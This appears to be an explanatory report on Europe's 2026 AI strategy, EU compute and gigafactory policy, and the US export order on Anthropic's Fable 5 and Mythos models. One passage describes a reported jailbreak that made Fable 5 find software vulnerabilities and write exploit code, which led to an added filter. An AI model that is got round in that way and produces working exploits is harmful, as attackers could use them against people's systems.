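# The September 2026 warning that Europe has one year to act on AI

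## Who issued the warning and what it said

A group of economists, former politicians and computer scientists published the policy document *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* on 14 September 2026. The group wants the EU and its member states to begin major changes to AI policy before the end of 2026, because it expects AI to advance very fast and the resulting wealth and power to concentrate outside Europe. Above all, it wants Europe to secure a reliable right to use the most powerful AI models, which foreign companies build and can withdraw.

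The strategy is non-binding. *Margrethe Vestager slår alarm* (Madsen, 2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T., describes it as a set of proposals on which the group thinks Europe should act. Its more than 40 recommendations are addressed to national governments and the European Commission, the EU's executive body. According to *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (trend, 2026), an Austrian news agency report, the group asks for an alliance of member states to secure supply chains and for more AI expertise inside European institutions. It also wants Europe to make AI data centres easier to build, protect critical infrastructure better against AI-enabled threats, and try to become the market leader in testing and safety technology. Most press reports highlighted the target of raising Europe's share of the world's AI computing capacity from about 5% to 15% by 2030.

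The "one year" comes from the headline of Stanciuc's report on the strategy's launch, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one year to act* (2026), published by the technology site The Next Web. The strategy's home page uses the phrase "beginning this year", which in mid-September meant a start within three and a half months. German reports focused more on decline. ntv's *Ökonomen fordern neue Strategie für Europas Wettbewerb um KI* (2026) led with the president of the ifo Institute, an economic research centre in Munich, and the danger of Europe's marginalisation. *Ökonomen warnen vor Marginalisierung Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), which drew on the ifo Institute's announcement, used the same word in its headline.

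A longer deadline appeared two weeks later. In an interview with Børsen, which Madsen quoted, the former EU commissioner Margrethe Vestager said she thought the critical window would close in three to five years. Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Vestager und Nobelpreisträger schlagen KI-Alarm* also gave that figure. Børsen's *Vestager og nobelprisvindere slår AI-alarm* (2026) described the window as closing month by month, which is close to the wording on the strategy's home page.

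The launch came on the Monday after a weekend in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for slower AI development, and his rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI backed him. A spokesman for Germany's digital minister responded that the ministry did not consider halting AI development in Europe workable, trend reported.

### The contributors

The people named in the headlines are members of the Senior Expert Council, a panel of 14. Monika Schnitzer, an economist at LMU Munich who chairs the German Council of Economic Experts, convened it. Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center, a Berlin think tank on the risks and effects of AI, was the editorial lead. Nič (2026) names these two as the document's initiators in *Evropa a špičková AI*, a Czech commentary on the whole document. He adds that KIRA is a small organisation that received just under €200,000 in donations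 in the previous year, according to the German lobbying register.

Philippe Aghion, of the Collège de France, shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics with Peter Howitt and Joel Mokyr. He and Howitt built a mathematical model in which firms invest in research to displace the market leader with a better product, then profit only until another firm displaces them. They used the model to show how this turnover, which economists call creative destruction, can keep a whole economy growing, and why a free market may produce too much or too little research.

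Vestager, a Danish politician, was the EU's competition commissioner from 2014 to 2024. From December 2019 she was also an executive vice-president of the Commission responsible for digital policy, and in 2021 she presented the Commission's proposal for the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. In September 2026 she complained that governments across the EU either did not take AI seriously enough or had other priorities.

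A second economics laureate on the council is Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 prize for work on how political and economic institutions affect prosperity. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal is one of the founders of deep learning, the technique behind current AI models. Marta Kwiatkowska is a professor of computing systems at Oxford, and Leo Varadkar is a former Taoiseach, or prime minister, of Ireland. The other members are:

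- Clemens Fuest, president of the ifo Institute
- Wolfgang Ischinger of the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting on defence and foreign policy
- Christoph Winter of the University of Cambridge and the Institute for Law & AI
- Michiel Bakker and Aleksander Mądry, both of MIT
- Anton Osika of Lovable, a Swedish company whose software builds applications from plain-language descriptions

The group is senior, and four of its 14 members are listed under German institutions. No member was a serving minister or commissioner, so the group could draw attention to the proposals but had no power to carry them out.

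Seven people, called the Research Leads, led the drafting: Ben Bucknall (University of Oxford), Noemi Dreksler (GovAI, an AI governance research organisation), Philip Fox (KIRA Center), Anton Leicht (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace), Conor McGlynn (Harvard Kennedy School), Milo Rignell (Institut Montaigne, a French think tank) and Frauke Stehr (Stifterverband, a German association that funds science and education).

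The council lent its reputation to an analysis that a few of the contributors had been developing for at least a year. A year before the document appeared, Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer (2025) argued in *KI-Rechenzentren in Deutschland* that a country needs its own AI computing capacity to stay competitive and sovereign, and set out Germany's existing capacity and future needs. Fox also co-wrote "Europe 2031", a widely read scenario from June 2026 in which Europe fails to act and becomes economically and politically marginal within a few years. AIDAQ's *After Europe 2031* (2026), which announced a workshop Fox gave in Berlin nine days after the launch, presents the strategy as the action plan to follow that wake-up call.

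### How the group wrote it

The group worked on *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* from May to September 2026, and the text covers events up to early September. All contributors took part in a personal capacity, so Ischinger was not speaking for the Munich Security Conference, nor Acemoglu for MIT. According to the drafting note, no company, government or EU institution funded, commissioned or edited the project. That statement does not mention foundations or private donors, so it leaves open whether any of them paid for part of the work.

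The Research Leads wrote the drafts with help from a larger group of Contributing Experts. Members of the Senior Expert Council reviewed the drafts and gave strategic advice. Special Advisors, among them Bertin Martens of the Brussels think tank Bruegel, helped with matters beyond the content. The Research Leads and the council members who do not work in industry made decisions about content, and Privitera settled any disagreements.

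The few industry experts could comment on drafts, but they had no vote or veto, and the other contributors were free to ignore their comments. Nič gives Lovable as an example, which makes Osika one of these experts even though he sits on the council. The limits address a possible conflict of interest, since companies that build or sell AI could gain from public spending on data centres. The experts could still influence the other contributors through argument, which is presumably why the group wanted them.

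The authors used generative AI to varying degrees for research, fact-checking, checking references and checking consistency between chapters, and in some chapters for literature searches and early drafts. They write that they reviewed all of its output and that the analysis, arguments and recommendations are their own. Privitera takes final responsibility for the content.

The group says that the strategy is not a consensus document and that being listed as a contributor does not imply endorsement of the whole. It means that the person took part in one of the roles above. Newspapers called Vestager and Schnitzer co-authors, which could give the impression that two Nobel laureates had signed off on every recommendation, but they had not. Aghion's statement that the whole Union must multiply its efforts tenfold is good evidence of his own view, but does not show that Bengio or Varadkar agrees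 with a given clause on data centre permits.

Acemoglu estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise productivity by less than 1% in total over ten years, whereas the strategy prepares for AI that remakes the economy by about 2030. He may have changed his mind since, or he may favour preparing for a future he considers unlikely. His place on the list doesn't show which.

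### Structure and scope

The document has two parts. Part A sets out the assumptions, the objectives for the EU and for individual countries, and the recommendations. It stands on its own and is meant for senior policymakers and general readers. Part B is for the officials who would carry out the recommendations. It contains the details of implementation and longer studies of AI computing and robotics. The authors organised the drafting around three themes, which they call pillars: access to the best AI models, economic strength, and safety.

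The first pillar shapes the rest. Europe could rely on foreign models under firm guarantees, or try to build its own that match the best. The authors discuss both options but focus on foreign models because they think a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

They left a great deal out, and they list it. The strategy does not deal with:

- how to help firms and public bodies adopt AI
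- military AI
- the effects of AI on news and public information
- the distribution of the gains from AI
- the environment
- education and child safety
- how to keep the development and use of AI centred on people
- the shape that democracy and civic life should take once such AI exists

The paper calls all of these omitted topics important and urgent, but two of the omissions still weaken it as a guide to policy. It opens with the danger that wealth from AI will concentrate outside Europe, yet it does not discuss who inside Europe would receive the share that the authors hope to win. It also recommends a very large data centre building programme without assessing AI's environmental impact, which is one of the first things that residents near a proposed site are likely to ask about.

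### The basic terms

*Transformative AI* here means systems that change the basic structures of society, such as the economy, science and geopolitics, much faster than any earlier technology. The definition is based on effects, not on test scores or whether a machine thinks like a person, so people can disagree about whether a given system qualifies, perhaps for years after it appears. The recommendations assume that such AI arrives by the end of the decade. The authors accept that this is open to dispute, as Nič notes, and they say the same of their other main premises: that access to the best models will then be vital to sovereignty and prosperity, that Europe has not secured it, and that Europe will therefore depend on decisions by foreign governments and companies.

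*Frontier AI* means "the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time". A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, from writing software to analysing a contract. The phrase "at a given time" matters most because a contract for one particular model would lose much of its value as soon as a stronger one came out. The authors therefore ask for *guaranteed access* to the best models available at any time, on terms that a foreign company or government cannot cancel at will.

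*AI compute* is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Training is the long calculation that produces a model, and running the model takes more computing for every task. A country whose firms use AI heavily therefore needs a lot of compute even if nobody there trains a model. Planners often measure data centres in gigawatts, a unit of electrical power, because electricity is among the hardest things to obtain for a new site.

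### Who decides what in the EU

No single body could carry out the strategy. The Commission proposes EU laws, but the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, have to pass them. The Cloud and AI Development Act is one such proposal; Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction* describes its four levels of protection for public-sector cloud and AI services. The Commission can act alone to enforce competition law and decide whether national subsidies are lawful. Member states control national security, most taxation, their choice of energy sources and, in practice, the permits for a data centre. They also issue export licences under common EU rules, so the Dutch government has a direct say over exports of chip-making machines by ASML, a Dutch company whose equipment the world's leading chipmakers need. The EU's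 next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, needs the agreement of every national government and the consent of Parliament. The budget amounts to only about 1% of the EU's yearly income, so large projects usually draw on national money too. The EU and participating states together offer up to €10 billion for the planned AI gigafactories, which are very large data centres with public support, according to stol.it's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories*. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI*, which argues for faster action, criticises finance ministers for protecting their control of capital markets and energy ministers for defending fragmented grids.

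## 2025 to summer 2026: the EU's own AI plans and earlier deadlines

For two years before the strategy appeared, people had been urging Europe to hurry, and the Commission had already promised some of what the strategy proposed, including very large data centres. By September 2026 the EU had passed one law for this purpose, was negotiating two more, and had opened a competition for data centres but not yet chosen any winners.

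### The Draghi report and the Munich paper

The EU's AI plans followed a report on European competitiveness that Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, wrote for the Commission and published in September 2024. He estimated that the EU needed an extra €750 billion to €800 billion of investment a year. On AI, he warned that heavy regulation, unclear enforcement and compliance costs were pushing talent and investment out of the EU, according to *Europe's AI Imperative* (Kasneci, Gasser and colleagues, 2025). He did not name a year after which it would be too late to act.

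Kasneci and seven colleagues at the Technical University of Munich came closer to setting a deadline, writing in a paper of 11 February 2025 that Europe was at a "now-or-never" moment. They wanted to raise Europe's share of world chip production from under 10% to at least 20%, and to set up a small council to coordinate AI standards across the EU. They also proposed replacing large subsidies with tax credits and vouchers for smaller firms, and reviewing the rules for fast-moving areas of AI every 18 months.

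The Munich paper never said what missing the moment would look like, so nobody can check whether Europe missed it. On chips, at least, little had changed sixteen months later, when the Commission was still proposing to double the EU's market share to 20%. The September 2026 strategy evidently assumes that there was still something to win, so either "now or never" was wrong in early 2025 or the strategy is too hopeful.

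### What the Commission promised and delivered

The EU announced its AI funding before its AI plan. At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced InvestAI, a €200 billion investment programme. According to Digital Watch's *EU partners with EIB to support AI gigafactories*, €20 billion of that was for up to five gigafactories. In *Europe 2031*, the scenario that Fox co-wrote, Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues argue that most of the total was renamed existing funds and private investment that the Commission hoped to attract.

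The *AI Continent Action Plan* of 9 April 2025 shaped the programme. It aimed to make the EU a global leader in AI, above all by building the computing infrastructure to train advanced models. It built on the AI factories that the EU had started in 2024, which are supercomputing centres that offer computing time and advice to start-ups and researchers. The plan was a policy paper and was not legally binding. By July 2026 the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers together, had 19 AI factories in progress, as it reported in *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Nine months earlier it had 13. The EU itself judges that even the most advanced AI factories can develop mainly mid-range models. The gigafactories were supposed to make more advanced models possible, but nobody had begun to build one under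 the scheme.

Two more policy papers followed in October 2025, neither of which created legal duties. The *Apply AI Strategy* dealt with the adoption of AI, and the Commission said it would mobilise about €1 billion for it. In her *Remarks* on the strategy, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said that only 13.5% of European companies were using AI. She wanted companies and public bodies to consider AI solutions first when making strategic decisions, and she wanted public bodies to favour European products. Planned projects included a network of medical screening centres and a toolbox of open-source software for public administrations. The *AI in Science Strategy* launched a pilot called RAISE to pool money, computing power, data and researchers.

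Virkkunen also announced a European initiative to develop frontier AI. France, Germany and the Commission planned to have the world's best-funded non-profit AI research organisation running by the end of March 2026. Juijn and colleagues report that they missed this deadline, that advisers disagreed about what the organisation should research, and that money was short. Juijn and colleagues are critics of EU policy, but this account comes from the part of their story that they present as fact.

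The *Technological Sovereignty Package* came out on 3 June 2026, after several postponements. The Commission wanted to make Europe less dependent on foreign suppliers, which provide more than 80% of its digital products, services, infrastructure and intellectual property, The National reported. Besides a strategy for open-source software and a plan for digital technology in the energy system, the package contained two draft laws:

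- *Chips Act 2.0* would support the design and manufacture of advanced chips and limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to the law firm Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026). The Commission put the cost of reaching a 20% market share by 2030 at €120 billion.
- The *Cloud and AI Development Act* is meant to triple Europe's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as Chandler (2026) explains in *EU Unveils Tech Sovereignty Package and Chips Act 2.0*. It would create zones where companies could build AI data centres faster, and reserve some critical public contracts, for instance in defence, for European technology.

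The Commission expected the data centres to need about €200 billion by 2036, mostly from private investors, and wanted another €100 billion for cloud and AI projects, including the gigafactories. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) notes that most of these figures are targets for money that the Commission hopes to mobilise. Juijn and colleagues calculate that the largest US cloud companies were spending four times as much in 2026 alone as the Commission expected the data centres to need over ten years.

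Parliament debated the package on 16 June, according to AK Europa's *Europe advances digital sovereignty* (2026), but still had to negotiate both laws with the Council. The laws remained drafts in September, so no chip factory or data centre had yet benefited from them.

### How the gigafactories work

The only binding measure was *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), which took effect on 20 January 2026. It gave EuroHPC the legal power to support gigafactories, which it defined as facilities that can handle very large AI models from development to large-scale use. Each must have at least three to four times as many of the most advanced AI processors as Europe's most powerful AI factory.

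A consortium of companies, investors and sometimes public bodies builds and runs the site. The EU may pay up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more countries must at least match the EU's contribution. The consortium pays the rest, along with all the running costs. If the equipment costs €3 billion, for example, the EU can contribute up to €510 million. If it pays the full amount and the national share is equal, the consortium would pay the remaining €1.98 billion.

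The regulation allows the EU to pay its share either by helping to buy the machines and owning part of them for at least five years, or by promising to buy computing time of the same value. EuroHPC chose to buy time. The consortium therefore receives the public money once the site is running and has to finance construction itself, although it can show its lenders a guaranteed customer. The EU and the countries receive computing time in proportion to what they pay. The EU must give its part free to public bodies, to certain EU-funded research projects, and to small and growing companies for their own innovation.

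EuroHPC opened the call for tenders for up to seven sites on 30 July 2026. The Commission estimated that each would cost at least €4 billion to €5 billion. Haeck (2026) reported in *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers* that four sites would be medium-sized, with 25,000 to 75,000 AI chips each, and three would be larger, with 40,000 to 100,000 each. The lower figures appear to describe the opening phase and the higher ones the later expansion. Public funding could reach €1 billion for a medium-sized site and €2 billion for a large one, with half coming from the EU. Under the 17% rule, a large site would need almost €5.9 billion in computing equipment to claim the full amount.

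The scheme totals €30 billion, with €5 billion from the EU, €5 billion from national governments and about €20 billion from private investors. The Commission at first seemed committed to a €20 billion fund but gradually reduced its contribution, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven gigafactories to train next generation AI technologies* (2026). Only €1 billion of the EU's €5 billion comes from the current budget. The other €4 billion depends on the next long-term budget, so bidders are planning an expansion with money the EU does not yet have.

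The timetable also slipped. In December 2025, Table.Media's *AI Gigafactories* (2025) reported that the start of the tender had moved to early 2026. EuroHPC's *FAQs AI Gigafactories* then gave the date as "February 2026 or later", and the call opened at the end of July with a deadline of 12 November. In October, EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). On 5 November, it extended the deadline for one of the call's two lots to 4 February 2027 because some countries had not finished the budget procedures for their share, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). The deadline for the other lot remained 3 December.

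Bidders on large contracts tend to submit late, so the absence of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little. In the informal round in 2025, companies had expressed interest in investing more than €230 billion, but that interest was not binding, whereas the tender asks for financing. The delays matter because the strategy assumes that transformative AI will arrive by the end of the decade. EuroHPC planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites running within 18 months. Even on that schedule, most would open in the second half of 2028, which leaves perhaps two years of use before the decade ends. Juijn and colleagues also estimate that a finished gigafactory would be about a tenth the size of the largest AI data centre in the US.

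### Would the gigafactories make Europe less dependent?

Five days before the strategy appeared, Open Future, a think tank that works on public digital infrastructure, argued in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that the scheme will probably depend on the same companies whose dominance it is supposed to reduce. More money and speed would not solve this problem. Public purchases cover only part of a gigafactory's income, so the consortium has to sell the rest of its capacity. The tender documents allow it to sell to hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google that run the world's largest cloud data centres. These customers may run their own services on the site, which "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty".

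Open Future adds that building so far ahead of demand is a bet on a particular kind of AI. If European firms and researchers turn out to need smaller models or more distributed computing, the EU will have paid for the wrong infrastructure and may have pushed them towards very large models.

The Commission's case is financial, because a facility that costs billions needs steady income from its first day and European demand may be too small at the start. The tender documents describe the public buyers as a "strategic anchor customer" whose guaranteed purchases make the investment less risky. Large foreign customers can fill the remaining capacity until European demand grows, but a bidder that relies on a few of them must present a dated plan for finding others. The Commission's impact assessment for the Cloud and AI Development Act notes that data centre operators in Europe already often lease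 new capacity to the three big American companies because those contracts pay back the investment sooner.

The law offers some protection by requiring a public body, with representatives of the Commission and the paying countries, to approve any access agreement with a foreign entity that might threaten the EU's security or autonomy, and any change in the site's ultimate ownership. It is hard to predict how strictly that body would use its veto, particularly against a customer that keeps the site solvent. The body has no power over the hardware. The chips remain American, as Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*, and the Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, NVIDIA and Qualcomm to secure them.

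Open Future's objection is therefore strong against the claim that gigafactories will free Europe from American technology. It is weaker against a more modest aim, central to *Europe 2031*, of having more of the world's AI computers in Europe, where European law applies.

### The "Europe 2031" scenario

Juijn and his six co-authors, a mix of AI researchers, think-tank staff and investors, published *Europe 2031* on 11 June 2026. It is a novella of nearly 20,000 words about Caroline, a Commission official whose warnings are ignored, and Christian, a German founder who has moved to California. It describes real events up to June 2026 and invented ones after that. Juijn and his co-authors say on the scenario's website (2026) that the storyline is not a prediction and that the exact dates are not the point. They wrote it mostly in their free time, with limited funding from the Arq Foundation,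 where two of them work, and none from the AI industry.

In the fictional part, the leaders of France, Germany and the Commission recognise in August 2026 that Europe has to change course. They choose the popular option of more money for European AI, four more gigafactories and a law that requires critical public services to use only European cloud and AI software by 2032. Agencies that switch early have weaker defences when a wave of cyberattacks comes in 2027. In 2029 the US rations access to its best models and roughly halves what European customers can buy. Two years later it demands control of ASML, and Europe has nothing else to bargain with.

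The underlying argument of *Summary* (2026) is that Europe needs leverage more than self-sufficiency. The paper argues that Europe is unlikely to catch up in large language models but could make itself hard to cut off by hosting far more of the world's AI computers, many of them American-owned, and by acting together with countries such as Japan, South Korea and Canada that also control parts of the supply chain. It also makes recommendations on robotics, and calls for labour law that makes dismissal easier but supports displaced workers, and for a positive account of what AI could do for society.

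Juijn and his co-authors also argue that efficiency does not replace computing power, because developers with more chips find efficient methods sooner. They disagree with the many Europeans, including the Munich professors, who saw the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that AI breakthroughs do not require enormous budgets. DeepSeek's cheap and capable models attracted wide attention in early 2025, but Juijn and his co-authors say a shortage of chips has held the company back ever since.

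The year 2026 matters because large data centres take years to build. If Europe decided in 2026 to host more of them, most of the extra capacity would start operating in 2030 or 2031, according to the scenario's *Compute Forecast*. By then the authors want Europe to have tripled its share of the world's AI computing to 15%. In the epilogue Caroline recalls the summer of 2026 as a couple of weeks when "it felt like the door was open". Construction time is a better reason for a deadline than the Munich paper offered, because it gives a cause. But the harm from delay would grow gradually. A decision in 2027 would bring the same data centres about a year later, and whether that is too late depends on when the US might start rationing.

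The story also depends on computing power staying scarce. American companies accept the loss of European sales in 2029 only because they can sell the same capacity at home. If chips were plentiful, they would have a strong reason to fight the restrictions.

Critics objected more to the recommendations than to the plot. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, said Europe should not copy the American model of hyperscalers and huge autonomous systems, because of the safety consequences. Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe thought spending public money on data centres with American partners would give Europe a false sense of security, and preferred to build on its strengths in lithography, chip packaging and specialised models. Schaefer (2026), who collected these reactions in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, also quotes Juijn's defence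 that few European firms can build at that scale and that, in the worst case, Europe could cut the power to an American data centre located in Europe. Cutting the power would also hurt the data centre's European customers, so the threat would work best if Europe never had to carry it out. Frederike Kaltheuner shares the urgency and the frustration with slow EU policy expressed in *Europe 2031*, but her reply is titled *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*.

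Two days after the scenario was published, the US government demanded that Anthropic cut off foreign users from its newest model, a kind of restriction that appears in the scenario only in 2029. The EU's gigafactory call, part of the slow process that Caroline dismisses in the epilogue, came in the summer, while the fast-track zones for data centres were still part of a draft law.

The authors did not then say the chance was lost. Two of the seven, Fox and Michiel Bakker, also worked on the September strategy, which still gave governments until the end of the year to start. Leicht's advice had heavily influenced the scenario's plot, and Privitera had commented on it, so the two documents are not independent assessments.

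## April to July 2026: access to the strongest American models is restricted

The strategy's main evidence that Europe depends on foreign decisions came from events only a few months before its publication. In spring 2026 an American company decided who could use the best model for finding security flaws, and for weeks it gave no EU body access. In June the US government barred foreigners from using that model's successor, and the company then withdrew it from nearly everyone.

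### ENISA's wait for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos in April as a model that could find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than most human experts. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that an early version, Mythos Preview, completed expert-level cybersecurity tasks more than 70% of the time, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reports that Anthropic kept the model off general sale because attackers could misuse it. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so they could use the model for defence.

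Early access matters because a model can quickly find zero-days, which are flaws that a program's maker does not yet know about. An attacker needs only one, so defenders have to find and repair as many as possible. Defenders who get such a model first have a head start until attackers obtain something similar. Outsiders gain a little when a Glasswing partner such as Apple repairs a product that they also use. But nobody in the programme is likely to search the software that a European grid operator or hospital wrote for itself. However, Reuters (2026) wrote on 1 June that fears of Mythos as a tool for attackers now looked overstated.

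The EU asked for access to Anthropic's Mythos model from April onwards. Anthropic and the Commission held four or five meetings without a result, according to The Next Web, while about 40 vetted American companies, some government bodies and later some British financial institutions received the model. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model during the spring. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying that the Commission would make sure it received Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act.

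Commission officials flew to San Francisco to ask for access in person. They met Anthropic on 29 May, and over the following weekend the company told the Commission that it would admit ENISA to Glasswing as its first EU body, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported. The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

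ENISA and Anthropic were still negotiating access to the model when the US government intervened. An ENISA official said in early June that the agency had no active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, and it was still due to meet Anthropic on 18 June. The American order therefore disrupted talks about access that ENISA did not yet have, although some accounts say the order cut the agency off, and CEPS lists it among those that already had the model.

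### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. A week earlier President Trump had signed an executive order on a voluntary scheme under which developers would show their most capable models to the government before release. The order said that it did not authorise mandatory licensing.

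The dispute began when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It made Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gives both sides' accounts of what followed in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). According to David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, the government asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks compared the result of the jailbreak to a working cyber weapon.

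Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit. If so, the order kept very little from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, though it says that Commerce Department researchers also judged its safeguards extraordinarily strong. Relations between the company and the administration were already bad because the Pentagon had tried earlier in the year to label Anthropic a supply chain risk.

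The Commerce Department's letter arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 p.m. in Washington (11:21 p.m. in Brussels). It required Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied inside the US as well as abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern.

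The order took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

European customers lost Fable 5 three days after it came out. The practical damage was small, because they could go back to Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.8, or use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and few are likely to have rebuilt much of their work around Fable in that time. A similar order would do far more harm to a bank or hospital that had relied on a model for a year, especially if the order also covered older models.

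### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for certain transactions. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to American exporters of chips and chip-making equipment about particular customers in China. But no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world. It was also the first time the US had used export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026).

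Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two rules cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation under that act lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. None of those countries is in the EU, so the regulation can hardly explain why a customer in Lyon needed a licence.

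Lawyers also doubted that using a model counts as an export. A user in Europe sends text to Anthropic's servers and receives text back, but the model's weights, the numbers someone else would need to run a copy, never leave the servers. The Commerce Department had stated in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

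Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers an argument Commerce might make, that access could pass on some of the technology. Foreign developers can put enormous numbers of questions to a model and train their own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The essay replies that the possibility of copying has not been enough to make something an export before. A determined engineer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the rules do not treat giving such a program to a foreigner in the US as an export.

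Rozenshtein found the government's authority at least plausible on its face, because a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build tools for cyberattacks. But he was writing the day before Bloomberg published the letter, which restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular kinds of answer.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order annulled. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. A European company in the same position could go without the model for weeks while a court considered its case, even if the case was good. If the remote access bill became law, much of the legal argument against such an order would no longer apply.

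### How access returned

American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply it to more than 100 trusted partners, both companies and institutions, and to their foreign employees. Fatimah reported in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (2026) that these partners were American. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that the controls remained in place for everyone else. Some early Glasswing testers, such as Cisco, had kept Mythos Preview throughout, presumably because the June letter named only the two newer models.

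Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained an additional filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time but also rejected harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, computing power for government testing, and quick warnings about serious jailbreaks. DW reported that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. European governments had no part in negotiating the terms on which their users regained access.

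ENISA waited longer for Mythos 5 than the American partners did. On 30 June, Anthropic was still discussing with the US government when international Glasswing partners could have the model. The Commission confirmed on 10 September, four days before the strategy appeared, that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. The confirmation came 11 weeks after the American partners regained access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* notes that Anthropic had a newer version by then, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not get.

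The US order caused only part of this delay, because ENISA and Anthropic had not agreed on terms before it came. It is also unclear whether the AI Office's new powers made a difference. They took effect in August, shortly before ENISA got access, but Regnier credited constructive collaboration with Anthropic. ENISA's delayed access is still better evidence for the strategy than the loss of Fable 5, because a defender that receives each model months late loses most of the head start that Glasswing was meant to provide.

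### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 returned to American partners, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of customers whose names it had shared with the government. It had planned an open launch but limited the release at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch.

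This delay lasted less than two weeks and got much less attention, but it may be the more likely pattern in future. Foreign customers received the model later than the chosen partners did, but the government did not have to take a working product away from anyone. That made the restriction politically easier than the one on Fable 5.

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, argues that the two cases together amount to licensing without a law, because no developer can treat a government request as optional after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but Conner accepts that another government might also have legitimately acted against Mythos. The administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. Europeans therefore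 could not tell which models it covered or, as Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), whether it prevented American companies from sharing models with other governments.

### The European reaction

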